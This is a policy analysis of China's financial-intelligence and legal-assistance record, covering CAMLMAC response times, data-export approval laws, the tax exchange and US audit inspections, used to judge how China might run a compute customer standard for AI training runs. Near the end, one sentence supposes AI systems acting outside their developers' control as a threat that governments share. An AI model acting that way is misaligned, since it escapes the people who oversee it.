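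The breakdown by country also contains an error. It lists 10 replies to the United States in 2013 and 23 in 2016, but gives its total as 23. The entries for 2013 also add up to ten more than the total for that year. The 10 is therefore probably a misprint, and the overall figure of 941 is probably right. A misprint would also fit with the American and Chinese units having signed their agreement only in December 2015.

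In 2015 requests rose by 79 per cent while replies rose by only 24 per cent. The next year replies nearly doubled. It looks as if a small office fell behind when requests jumped and then largely caught up, although a change in how CAMLMAC counted could produce the same pattern.

Macau received 378 of the 941 replies, and Hong Kong received 63. Both are part of China, so foreign countries received the other 500 over five years, about 100 a year, led by Singapore (85), Belgium (77), Japan (72) and France (70). These 500 are the relevant replies for judging how CAMLMAC might treat a foreign government. But FATF did not break down the incoming requests by country, so its figures don't show whether CAMLMAC answered Macau more reliably than it answered France.

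### Why CAMLMAC rarely asks

CAMLMAC received about 37 requests for each one it sent. Of its 34 requests, 24 went to Hong Kong and Macau. Only ten went to foreign countries in five years: three each to Singapore and the United States, and one each to Canada, Nepal, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The PBC's branch in Shanghai, an international financial centre, had exchanged no information with foreign units by July 2018.

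Chinese officials said they could find most of the information they needed inside the country. The assessors replied that this might be true for a few types of crime, but not for money laundering or most crimes that produce large sums. China's own risk assessment described criminals sending money abroad through underground banks, bank cards and smuggled cash. After that, only the foreign bank can show where the money went next.

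A better explanation, which FATF also gives, is that China ran few investigations into money laundering itself. Its police usually pursued the underlying fraud or embezzlement and were less interested in the people who moved the money afterwards. In 2017 CAMLMAC sent 29 requests, nearly as many as in the previous five years combined. The increase could be the start of a real change or part of the preparation for the assessors' visit in July 2018.

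The same imbalance appears in other channels, though to a lesser degree:

| Channel | Received | Sent | Received for each one sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial intelligence, 2012–2016 | 1,244 | 34 | 36.6 |
| Legal assistance through the justice ministry, 2012–2016 | 1,228 | 123 | 10.0 |
| Police cooperation, 2012–2017 | 13,946 | 1,506 | 9.3 |
| Extradition, from 2012 | 34 | 103 | 0.3 |

China made about three times as many extradition requests as it received. The two counts cover slightly different periods, since the count of China's own requests runs to mid-2018, but that is too small a mismatch to explain the gap. China also used less formal methods. Between 2014 and 2016, its campaigns brought back 2,566 people from 90 countries, and officials told the assessors that they had "persuaded" some fugitives to return and repay the money.

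This suggests that China asks for help fairly often when its leadership wants the result. A compute authority might send few requests about ordinary private customers but many about a Chinese developer that had moved its training abroad without permission. China also has a reason to limit requests about computing, because the foreign government learns from each one whom China is investigating. That matters more when the subject is a leading AI company than when it is a fraudster.

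### Legal assistance

To prosecute someone over an illegal training run, a foreign government would need evidence from China and would have to request it through legal assistance. In China, the ministries of justice, foreign affairs and public security and the national prosecutor's office handle these requests. The four keep separate statistics and sometimes count the same request twice. Just over half the requests arrive through the justice ministry.

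Before anyone collects evidence, officials check whether the request complies with Chinese law and any applicable treaty. This can take up to five weeks, or only days if the matter is urgent. A court or a provincial office may then have to carry out the request. To freeze or confiscate assets, China must first open a domestic procedure and obtain a Chinese court decision. Some countries had good experiences, while others complained of delays and of requests that China never answered or explained.

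Extradition can take much longer. Japan asked China in June 2014 to detain a Brazilian suspect, and China handed him over in January 2017. China granted only four of the 34 extradition requests it received between 2012 and 2017. FATF found the explanations for the others reasonable. In 11 cases, for example, the requesting country had not supplied further information.

Even at its fastest, legal assistance is a way to punish people for a past training run. A government trying to find out about a run in progress would depend on intelligence.

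### Information that nobody requested

One of the best cases China showed the assessors began with a foreign tip. A former official suspected of embezzlement, whom FATF calls Q, had fled abroad in 2011. In May 2015 Singapore's financial intelligence unit told CAMLMAC that Q had several accounts at a bank there and was the beneficial owner of a company and a fund in the British Virgin Islands. CAMLMAC then analysed more than 700 accounts and 270,000 transaction records, and linked Q's money to two people suspected of running underground banks.

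Chinese police later asked a foreign unit, through CAMLMAC, about houses that Q had bought. They also gave evidence to American investigators, who were pursuing him too. CAMLMAC could not easily have requested the information that Singapore sent, because a unit has to suspect that an account exists before it can ask about it.

CAMLMAC had the legal power to volunteer information in the same way. The evaluation gives figures for requests and replies but not for tips that CAMLMAC sent abroad. FATF recommended that it send more. The Egmont Group's *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), which compares countries' results on international cooperation and financial intelligence, found that slow replies and few unprompted disclosures recur among countries with moderate or low effectiveness. China was rated moderate for international cooperation.

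CAMLMAC rarely volunteered intelligence to foreign governments, and the main exception was an arrangement with Australia. From November 2016, it checked every key report, the more serious kind of suspicious transaction report, for links to Australia and shared the results with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit. The two units exchanged data monthly. The arrangement may have worked because nobody had to decide in each case whether a suspicion was strong enough to justify a tip.

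The Australian arrangement would be a good model for compute reporting, but the evidence for it is limited. FATF did not say how many reports the two countries exchanged or whether the reports led to arrests. It is also unclear whether the exchange continued after relations deteriorated sharply from 2020.

### China and the Egmont Group

The Egmont network began 30 years ago with a dozen financial intelligence units and now has 182, according to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026). Members share a secure communications system, but China was not a member at the time of the 2019 evaluation.

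China applied to join the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units in 2005 but attached a condition, although FATF's standards require an unconditional application. FATF did not say what the condition was. The usual explanation is that it concerned Taiwan, whose unit was already a member and whose participation in international bodies Beijing often opposes.

The application was still outstanding in 2021, and it is unclear whether China has joined since. CAMLMAC was still building its own network of agreements, and signed one with Fiji's unit in November 2021 (Fiji FIU, *FIU signs MOU with CAMLMAC*, 2021).

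Joining the Egmont Group would probably help other countries more than it would help China. At the time of the evaluation, the group had 159 members and CAMLMAC had 52 agreements, so more than 100 members had no agreement under which to request information from CAMLMAC. CAMLMAC itself sent requests to only eight jurisdictions between 2012 and 2016.

A dispute over Taiwan would be more serious in a network for compute authorities, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and other governments would have a strong reason to include it. A compromise is possible, since China and Taiwan both belong to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional body linked to FATF, where Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". But if the founders didn't settle the question before creating the network, China might stay out.

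### Contacts with the United States

In 2016, the first full year of the agreement between the American and Chinese units, CAMLMAC sent the United States 23 replies and three requests. American investigators relied much more on direct contact with the Chinese police, sending them an average of 230 requests a year. FATF does not separately report what share of these requests the police answered, so the figure does not show how well the channel worked.

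Political disputes can close these channels quickly. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on drug control, cross-border crime and legal assistance in criminal cases. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drug control in November 2023, and a joint working group began meeting in January 2024. In April 2024, the US Treasury and the PBC announced a regular exchange on money laundering.

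Cooperation with the United States produced at least one visible result. In June 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against 24 people in a case involving Chinese underground bankers accused of laundering more than $50 million in drug money for associates of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. Chinese police said they had arrested a suspect after receiving information from the United States.

China had its own reason to help, because underground bankers sell the cartels' dollars to Chinese customers who want to move more money abroad than Chinese law allows. One arrest does not show that the two countries' financial intelligence units were exchanging more information, since police cooperation alone may have led to it.

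Drug-money laundering is a favourable case for cooperation because neither government defends the people involved. In computing, one government might regard the customer as a national champion or depend on it for military work. Either side could also easily suspend a compute exchange during a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports, when the other side would most want information.

### Response times and the length of a training run

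Suppose a company registered in China rents 10,000 chips from a provider in Singapore for the 90-day training run described earlier. The run uses computing at a steady rate and reaches the reporting threshold on its last day. At the halfway point, on day 45, the provider alerts Singapore's compute authority, which immediately asks its Chinese counterpart who is behind the company. If the Chinese authority were as fast as CAMLMAC, its reply would arrive as follows:

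| Type of request | CAMLMAC's response time | Reply arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 6 to 8 working days | About day 55 |
| Non-urgent | About two months | About day 105 |
| Ownership, in the two cases China presented | Two to five months | Day 105 to day 195 |

Only the urgent reply would arrive before training ended. Real runs can be shorter than 90 days. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training the largest model on about 16,000 chips, but does not say this was the whole run.

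A much larger run would leave more time to act. If the customer used ten times the threshold over the same 90 days, it would reach the halfway warning on about day five, and an ordinary reply would arrive around day 65. Singapore would still have more than three weeks to order the provider to stop. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes twice-yearly usage reports, but under that schedule the run could end before the Singapore authority had any reason to inquire about it.

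A late reply could still help Singapore work out who had broken an agreement and stop the same customer from renting again. But the developer would already have the finished model and could copy it in far less time than training took.

Few customers rent thousands of chips, so the compute authority would probably receive far fewer requests than CAMLMAC and could treat every one as urgent. Officials would have more difficulty deciding whether to release the information, especially if the customer had military or state connections, and Chinese law on sending records abroad could require further approvals. CAMLMAC's urgent response time is therefore a reasonable estimate for requests about ordinary private companies, but probably too optimistic for requests about sensitive ones.

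An exchange like the one with Australia would avoid some of this delay. Each month, China could send Singapore the names of the owners of Chinese companies that had registered to rent large amounts of computing in Singapore, and Singapore could do the same for its companies registering in China. Singapore would then have the owners' names before training began. For this to work, China would have to check the owners in advance and include state-owned customers, whose ownership filings need only name a legal representative.

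## Chinese law on sending records abroad, and two cases of sharing

If a Chinese authority is slow to respond, its foreign counterpart might write directly to the company that holds the records. The company would probably refuse, because several Chinese laws forbid it to answer without the Chinese government's approval. Those laws still allow Chinese authorities to send the same records abroad, and in two fields, tax and auditing, those authorities have agreed to give foreign governments regular access.

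### Who has to approve

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) governs criminal cases. Under Article 4, no company or person in China may give a foreign state evidence or other help covered by the law unless the relevant Chinese authorities approve. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) called this the first compulsory approval process for sending such material out of China.

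To get the evidence, a foreign government has to request legal assistance, usually through the justice ministry. The bodies that can decide on a request include the police ministry, the national prosecutor's office, the state security ministry, the supreme court and the National Supervisory Commission, which investigates corruption. A government that has no treaty with China applies through diplomatic channels and promises to give China similar help. The Chinese body can agree, attach conditions, or postpone help that might disrupt a Chinese investigation. If it refuses, it has to give reasons. This requirement should address one of the complaints foreign governments made to FATF's assessors a few months before the law passed.

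China's grounds for refusing requests could be a serious obstacle in cases about compute. China may refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under Chinese law, so a foreign prosecutor pursuing an unreported training run might get nothing unless China had also made that a crime. China may also refuse requests about political or purely military offences, and the justice ministry can reject outright a request that clearly harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Even after a successful request, the foreign government needs new permission to use the evidence for anything other than the original case. Without that permission, it could not pass a customer's records to a third country where the same customer was renting chips.

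China's courts, prosecutors and ministries did not issue the first implementing rules until April 2024, according to Han Kun.

The other laws apply outside criminal cases as well. The table compares the four articles.

| Article | What it covers | What a company in China must do | What the Chinese government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal assistance law, Article 4 | Evidence and other help in criminal cases | Get approval first | Grant requests under a treaty or on a promise of reciprocity |
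| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China, if the recipient is a foreign court or law enforcement body | Get approval first | Handle requests under treaties, agreements or reciprocity |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in China, for the same recipients | Get approval first | The same |
| Revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, Article 50 | Direct foreign demands on financial institutions that breach reciprocity or lack China's agreement | Not act on its own, and report the demand | Exchange information under treaties or reciprocity |

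The broadest provision is Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It restricts giving any data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body, whether the data is a customer's invoice or a military secret. It also applies to foreign companies with operations in China, according to the law firm Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). Breaking it can cost a company up to five million yuan (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from complying with foreign legal demands.

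Two points in the wording of Article 36 would matter to a compute provider. If a Chinese cloud company rents out chips in Singapore and keeps its customer files there, the article does not seem to apply to those files, but it does apply if the only copy is held at the company's head office in Hangzhou. The article also does not specify whether a regulator counts as a law enforcement body. A foreign compute authority that only collected reports might not count as one, but a cautious company would ask Beijing before relying on that.

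Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, as translated in Prighter's *Chapter III (Art. 38 - 43)*, applies the same rule to personal information. A beneficial owner's name, birth date and identity number are personal information, so a provider would also need approval under this law before sending them to a foreign investigator.

Article 50 of the revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, in the Chinese text on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's website, applies when a foreign government or organisation goes directly to a bank for customer records, or tells it to freeze or move money in China, in breach of reciprocity or without China's agreement. The bank must not comply on its own initiative and must promptly tell its regulator. A bank that complies anyway faces a fine of up to five million yuan, plus one to five times any direct loss it causes.

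The same article makes an exception that lets a bank give foreign regulators summary information about its compliance or business once it has reported the request to the Chinese authorities. Zheng, Yan and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, noted when the law passed that nobody had defined this summary information or explained how banks should report. A similar exception for computing would be useful because a provider could tell a foreign regulator how many of its customers had crossed the threshold, without naming them, and would only have to notify Beijing first. But Article 50 applies to financial institutions, so it would not help a cloud company.

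### Three banks in contempt

Chinese banks faced conflicting demands from American and Chinese law before most of these articles existed. American prosecutors suspected a Hong Kong company of moving money for a North Korean state bank, and in December 2017 they subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records on the company. Two of the banks had branches in the United States, and the third only held accounts with American banks. All three refused, arguing that Chinese law barred them from handing over the records directly and that the prosecutors should use the two governments' 2000 agreement on legal assistance.

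In the spring of 2019 a federal judge in Washington held the banks in contempt and set fines of $50,000 a day. An appeals court upheld her orders that July, in a decision published as *In re Sealed Case*. The appeals judges accepted that the subpoenas conflicted with Chinese law, but gave more weight to the American interest in cutting off money for North Korea's weapons. They also doubted that a request to the Chinese government would produce the documents, given China's past record.

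The prosecutors spent more than a year and a half getting to that point, and they could do it only because the banks needed access to dollars. A Chinese compute provider with no business in the United States would have little reason to fear an American court.

Both governments have since sharpened the conflict. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress widened the power to subpoena foreign banks that hold accounts with American ones. Article 49 of China's revised law similarly lets Chinese investigators require cooperation from foreign banks that hold accounts in China, on the basis of reciprocity or an agreement with the other country. A foreign bank that refuses risks fines and a place on the PBC's list of people and organisations that nobody in China may deal with. Zheng and colleagues read Articles 49 and 50 together and concluded that if China can make such demands, banks in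 China should also be free to answer foreign regulators on the same terms. That reading would soften Article 50 considerably, but no regulator seems to have confirmed it.

### Bank accounts and foreign tax offices

Chinese banks routinely collect account information that China's tax authority shares with foreign tax authorities under the Common Reporting Standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published this international standard in 2014. Chinese banks began checking accounts under it in July 2017, and the tax authority first exchanged information in September 2018.

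Suppose a woman who lives in France has savings at a bank in Shanghai. When she opens the account, the bank asks where she is resident for tax. Each year it reports her name, address, tax number, balance and interest to the Chinese authorities, and the tax authority sends the information to France. France does the same for Chinese residents with accounts in Paris. French officials don't have to suspect her of anything or know that the account exists, and no Chinese official has to decide whether to answer a request about her.

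This avoids the approval problem because the bank gives the records only to its own government, which sends them on under an international agreement. China's Measures on due diligence for non-residents' accounts carry out a convention on mutual help in tax matters and an agreement between tax authorities on automatic exchange. The Measures cover banks, custodians, investment firms and some insurers, and forbid these institutions to help customers hide their identity or assets.

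For some corporate accounts, the bank must also identify the people who control the company and determine where they live for tax purposes. In 2018, the year the exchanges started, FATF's assessors found that Chinese banks were bad at identifying owners. Some of the early data must therefore have been wrong or incomplete, even if China sent it on time. The newer ownership rules should help.

More than 100 jurisdictions take part in the Common Reporting Standard. China exchanges records only with those where both sides have agreed to do so, so its own list may be shorter. The United States has never joined and has its own system, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), under which foreign banks report on American customers and the United States sends less information back. Washington and Beijing reached the outline of a FATCA agreement in 2014 but do not appear to have signed one.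 China's participation in the standard shows that it will exchange records with many governments at once, including close American allies, but does not show how it would treat the United States.

China also benefits from the exchange, because information from other governments makes it much easier to find residents with undeclared foreign income. Residents owe tax on their worldwide income, but for years few declared what they earned abroad. In 2025 tax offices in several parts of the country publicised cases in which they had made residents pay tax on foreign income. The information China sends in return is about people who live elsewhere, so it seldom exposes anyone the government would want to protect.

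### American inspectors and Chinese audits

China resisted for much longer when the United States wanted to inspect its auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which contain the notes and evidence behind a company's accounts. Hundreds of Chinese companies sold shares in New York while Chinese authorities kept those papers from the board, citing sovereignty and state secrets. As late as 2021, the board had never completed a full inspection of an audit firm headquartered in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*.

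American regulators had tried to get audit papers directly from the firms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five international accounting networks for refusing to hand over their papers. The firms said that doing so would break Chinese law. A judge ordered a six-month suspension for four of them in January 2014, and a year later the four settled for $500,000 each. By then the SEC had begun to receive papers through its Chinese counterpart, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). This helped the SEC with particular investigations but did not allow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms.

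China tightened its own rules in the meantime. A revised Securities Law, in force from March 2020, had the same pattern as the four articles above. It barred foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and required Chinese approval before anyone sent documents about securities business out of the country.

The position changed after Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must determine whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms, and that the SEC must then act against companies that use those firms. After three consecutive years without full access, the SEC would ban trading in those companies' shares. In December 2021 the PCAOB found that Chinese authorities were obstructing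 its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, which started the three-year period.

Eight months later, on 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong testing it. The board chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. According to TMTPost, the board reported that its staff saw complete working papers, kept the information they needed, and could interview everyone involved in the audits.

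The CSRC gave a different account, in which the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators and Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both accounts may be accurate, since Chinese officials could pass on papers and sit in the room while the inspectors still chose what to read and whom to question. This let Beijing say that no foreign agency was operating alone on its territory and the board say that it had complete access.

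In December 2022 the board withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong. It credited the threat of delisting, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. An official American statement from the same day, reproduced in CCH's *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), was less celebratory, with a complaint that compliance had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress.

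The board's access seems to have been real. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined for its first reports on the two firms, published in May 2023. That result would have been unlikely if the board had seen only carefully prepared files. That November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of three companies, including the coffee chain Luckin, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

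On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They included PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, and were among the most sensitive Chinese companies listed there. They gave commercial reasons such as cost, but the timing suggests that Beijing also wanted to limit how long Americans could read their auditors' files. The board said the audits it chose in 2022 still included large state-owned enterprises, so not every state company avoided inspection. In computing, the equivalent would be for China to move its most sensitive customers to data centres outside the agreement.

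The arrangement was still working in October 2026. The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Washington was examining the agreement more closely at the time. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported the American position that inspections in China would meet the usual standard and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

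That access has lasted four years, through disputes over chips, tariffs and Taiwan. One reason may be that the penalty for ending it is clear in advance. The board can reconsider its finding each year, and in December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. China signed the audit agreement in August 2022, the same month it suspended cooperation on criminal cases, so it was evidently willing to protect cooperation in one area while suspending it in another.

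### Sharing compute records between governments

The tax and audit cases suggest that a compute customer standard should rely on an agreement between governments that fixes in advance which records they will share, rather than on demands to companies. The monthly exchange of owners' names suggested earlier for China and Singapore would work this way. A Chinese provider would report only to its own government, so it would not have to break Article 36, and no official would have to approve each disclosure.

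Governments would have to exchange compute records much faster than they exchange tax data. An account opened in January 2025 appears in that year's data, which governments normally exchange by September 2026. A 90-day training run that started the same month the account was opened would have finished long before then.

An official channel between governments does not guarantee prompt sharing, since CAMLMAC has been slow to reply to other governments. The tax exchange and CAMLMAC's arrangement with Australia both use a fixed format, which probably matters at least as much as the official channel.

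Two cases can support only a modest version of this argument. Both are successes, and a fair test would also count the arrangements that China rejected or allowed to lapse. They also succeeded for different reasons. China joined the tax exchange along with most of the world's financial centres and gained information it could use. It opened its audit papers under threat, and in return its companies kept their access to American investors. A compute standard would require China and the United States to exchange records routinely and as equals. Neither case shows this, because the tax case does not involve the United States and the audit case is not a regular two-way exchange.

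The cases are better evidence of what Chinese law allows than of Beijing's willingness to share records. Chinese companies will often cite the approval rules when they refuse a foreign demand, and they may be right to do so. But under the same legal system, Chinese banks' records have gone to foreign tax offices and American inspectors have read Chinese audit files. If China refused to share compute records through an agreed official channel, foreign governments should treat the refusal as a political choice.

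## How far the financial record predicts conduct on computing

China's record in finance is a good guide to how it would run a compute customer standard only if four things are true:

1. The duties in computing take much the same administrative capacity as those in finance.
2. The same state controls which records leave the country.
3. It has similar motives for doing the work.
4. Other countries can put similar pressure on it.

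Capacity matters most for the duties that officials carry out at home, such as tracing owners and inspecting providers. What China tells foreign governments depends far more on motive and pressure, which is where computing and finance differ most. China's ratings also need to be compared with other countries' ratings. If nearly every country gets a low grade for a duty, China's low grade mainly shows that the duty is hard and is a poor reason to expect China to do worse than its partners.

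### How China compares with other FATF members

Nearly every country has trouble finding out who owns companies. In FATF's 2022 summary of its global results, about 52 per cent of countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 per cent were effective in practice, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. Across FATF's standards as a whole, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but many still struggled to act on them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). A gap between law and practice is therefore normal, though China's is wide.

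The United States once had the same low grade as China on ownership (Recommendation 24). FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found "serious gaps in the legal framework" that kept officials from getting accurate ownership information in time. Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which made companies report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US financial intelligence unit. Reporting began in January 2024, and that year FATF raised the American rating from non-compliant to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). Some gaps remained. JD Supra noted that American states did not expressly forbid nominee directors, a weakness FATF also found in China.

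The upgrade did not last. In March 2025, after domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports, FinCEN exempted them and US persons from reporting. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the Treasury had not determined how to fill the resulting gap. In August FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026).

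FATF's assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and FATF published their evaluation on 1 December. Pycraft (2026) quotes the main findings in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. FATF again gave the country a low rating on the transparency of company ownership and now considers it only partially compliant with Recommendation 24. The assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, compared with the 32 million companies that Congress's law originally covered. The United States is dismantling its ownership register while China builds one, although FATF has not yet graded China's.

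The table compares the ratings for effectiveness that bear most directly on a compute customer standard.

| Evaluation | Customer checks and other preventive measures | Company ownership | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2019 | Low | Low | Moderate |
| United States, 2016 | Moderate | Low | Substantial |
| United States, 2026 | High or substantial in finance, low elsewhere | Low | High or substantial |
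| Canada, 2026 | Moderate in finance and elsewhere | Moderate | Substantial |

FATF's fifth round grades financial businesses separately from non-financial ones such as lawyers and estate agents, and it grades preventive measures together with supervision, so the first column is only roughly comparable between rounds. The Canadian entries are inferred from two summaries. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports six substantial ratings, five moderate and none lower, and the weaker areas listed in McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026) seem to account for all five moderate ones.

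Poor coverage of businesses outside finance is also common. In 2024 the United States was non-compliant with the same three Recommendations on those businesses as China, and Canada's anti-money-laundering law still leaves out lawyers. India did better overall, and FATF put it in the lighter of its two follow-up tracks in 2024, but its rules on its own senior officials were also incomplete. These failings give little reason to single out China.

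China's weakness lies less in its laws than in how effectively it applies them. FATF rates China compliant or largely compliant with 31 of the 40 Recommendations, and the United States with 30. Yet it rated the United States high or substantial on nine of the 11 effectiveness outcomes, and China on only three. The two site visits were eight years apart, and China has rewritten much of its law since its 2018 visit, so the gap may have narrowed. A gap probably did exist in 2018, because FATF had already rated the United States high or substantial on eight outcomes in 2016.

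China and the United States received the same low grade on ownership. However, American investigators could identify owners in complex cases, though not systematically, because they lacked the information. Chinese police in 2018 often did not look beyond the person who first received the money. American penalties have also been larger. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion after handling more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting the activity in time. China's penalty against Tenpay, large by Chinese standards, was a little over $400 million.

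The weaknesses that most distinguish China are generic monitoring by banks, poor application of UN sanctions and a reluctance to start exchanges with foreign governments. FATF's ratings for international cooperation suggest that the United States and Canada work with foreign governments better than China does. A compute standard that relied on officials volunteering information would therefore depend on one of the things China has done worst.

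### Would China have the administrative capacity?

China probably has more than enough capacity to run a compute customer standard for its large cloud companies. Its financial institutions already file billions of reports a year. If 500 customers a year came near a computing threshold, an official would have about two files per working day, few enough to read each one and telephone the provider about anything odd. The assessors' criticism of generic software would hardly apply, because officials would not need software to choose which customers to examine.

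Reports on computing would also be easier to check against physical evidence. Money can pass through five accounts in an afternoon, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips in one or a few buildings for weeks and uses a great deal of electricity. If a provider reported little use while its data centre was running near full power, an inspector would at least have grounds to question the report, whereas there is no comparably simple check on what banks report.

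Staffing would be harder at first. The PBC had thousands of examiners who knew how to read a customer file. A compute supervisor would need people who could also read usage logs and tell a training run from heavy use of a finished model. Those people can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. China has plenty of AI engineers, so the shortage seems more likely to delay inspections than to prevent them.

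Experience with crypto-assets suggests caution about new sectors in general. FATF revised its criteria for crypto-asset businesses in 2019, but by April 2026 only 51 of the 149 jurisdictions it had assessed (34 per cent) were largely compliant, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026). Large computing providers should be easier to bring under the rules because data centres can't easily move abroad. Small resellers would be much more like crypto firms, which are numerous and can relocate easily.

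The financial record probably understates China's capacity to check private customers of large providers. It is more accurate for resellers, but it offers almost no guidance on companies that train models on their own machines, because in finance there is nearly always a bank between the customer and the money.

### State secrecy and state motives

The Chinese state would control computing records as it does financial ones, and its approval rules for sending data abroad already apply to both. But different officials would probably make the decisions. The PBC has worked with FATF for about two decades, and its staff routinely meet foreign central bankers. Officials at the industry ministry or the internet regulator have had less practice exchanging files with foreign governments and have less to gain from it in their careers. So even if China's leaders cared equally about both standards, the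 computing standard might start with less cooperative officials in charge.

China's motives differ even more. The government had its own strong reasons to track dirty money, because corrupt officials and wealthy people were moving it out of the country. FDD's *Credibility Gap* (2019) cites an estimate by Global Financial Integrity, a research group, that $1.08 trillion left China illicitly between 2002 and 2011. Such estimates are based on mismatches in trade and payment statistics and may be very inaccurate, but Beijing has acted as though the problem is large. Better customer checks help it enforce its limits on capital outflows, and intelligence from other countries helps it find fugitives.

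FDD also describes cases in which the rules conflicted with China's foreign policy. In 2017 the US Treasury found that Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank near the North Korean border, had given North Korea access to the international financial system. FDD adds that Chinese authorities took no serious action against Karl Lee, a businessman in China whom the Treasury had sanctioned over supplies to Iran, although his activities had been known for more than a decade. FDD is a hawkish critic of both China and Iran, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials in such cases were unwilling to act or just slow. Still, a case involving a sensitive compute customer would resemble these cases much more than it would resemble telecom fraud, so predictions of cooperation based on ordinary policing look optimistic.

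Beijing would have its own reasons to want customer records for computing. US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and the government presumably wants to know who is using them. It also regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public. Sharing the records would be harder for Beijing, because even an innocuous report could reveal what China can build.

Suppose China told a foreign government that ten customers had each used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the past six months, the size of the 90-day run described earlier. Using the same chips and the same 40 per cent utilisation, an analyst abroad could work out the minimum hardware behind the total:

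10 × 10,000 chips × 90 days ÷ 182 days ≈ 49,500 chips running for the whole period

Each additional compute report would improve the estimate of how many chips China has. If the total exceeded what China could have lawfully bought or made itself, the reports would also be evidence of smuggling. A suspicious transaction report about a fraudster does not reveal this kind of information. China might therefore apply customer checks rigorously at home and still refuse to share the results.

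China is more likely to cooperate over customers that both it and the United States fear. Criminals and terrorists who rent computing through shell companies threaten China as much as anyone, and so could AI systems that act outside their developers' control. China would have much the same motive to act against them as it had when it arrested a suspect in the drug-money investigation with the United States, so the financial record seems a fair guide to how it would treat them. The record probably overstates how far China would cooperate over a leading Chinese AI company. For a military customer, only the cases in which China withheld information offer much guidance.

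### Can other countries apply the same pressure?

FATF's main threat is the grey list, and China came fairly close to the review that can lead to listing. In the fourth round, FATF opened this review if a country was rated low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two rated low, or below largely compliant on 20 or more Recommendations. China was rated low or moderate on eight outcomes and below largely compliant on 18 Recommendations. FDD argued in 2019 that there was a plausible case for reviewing China anyway, but FATF has never listed it.

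China could not assume that its size would protect it, since FATF grey-listed two other G20 members, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. The list changes often. FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, and in October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. Listing does not by itself oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with the country (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). Banks decide for themselves, so a government cannot end the pressure by negotiating with a single counterpart.

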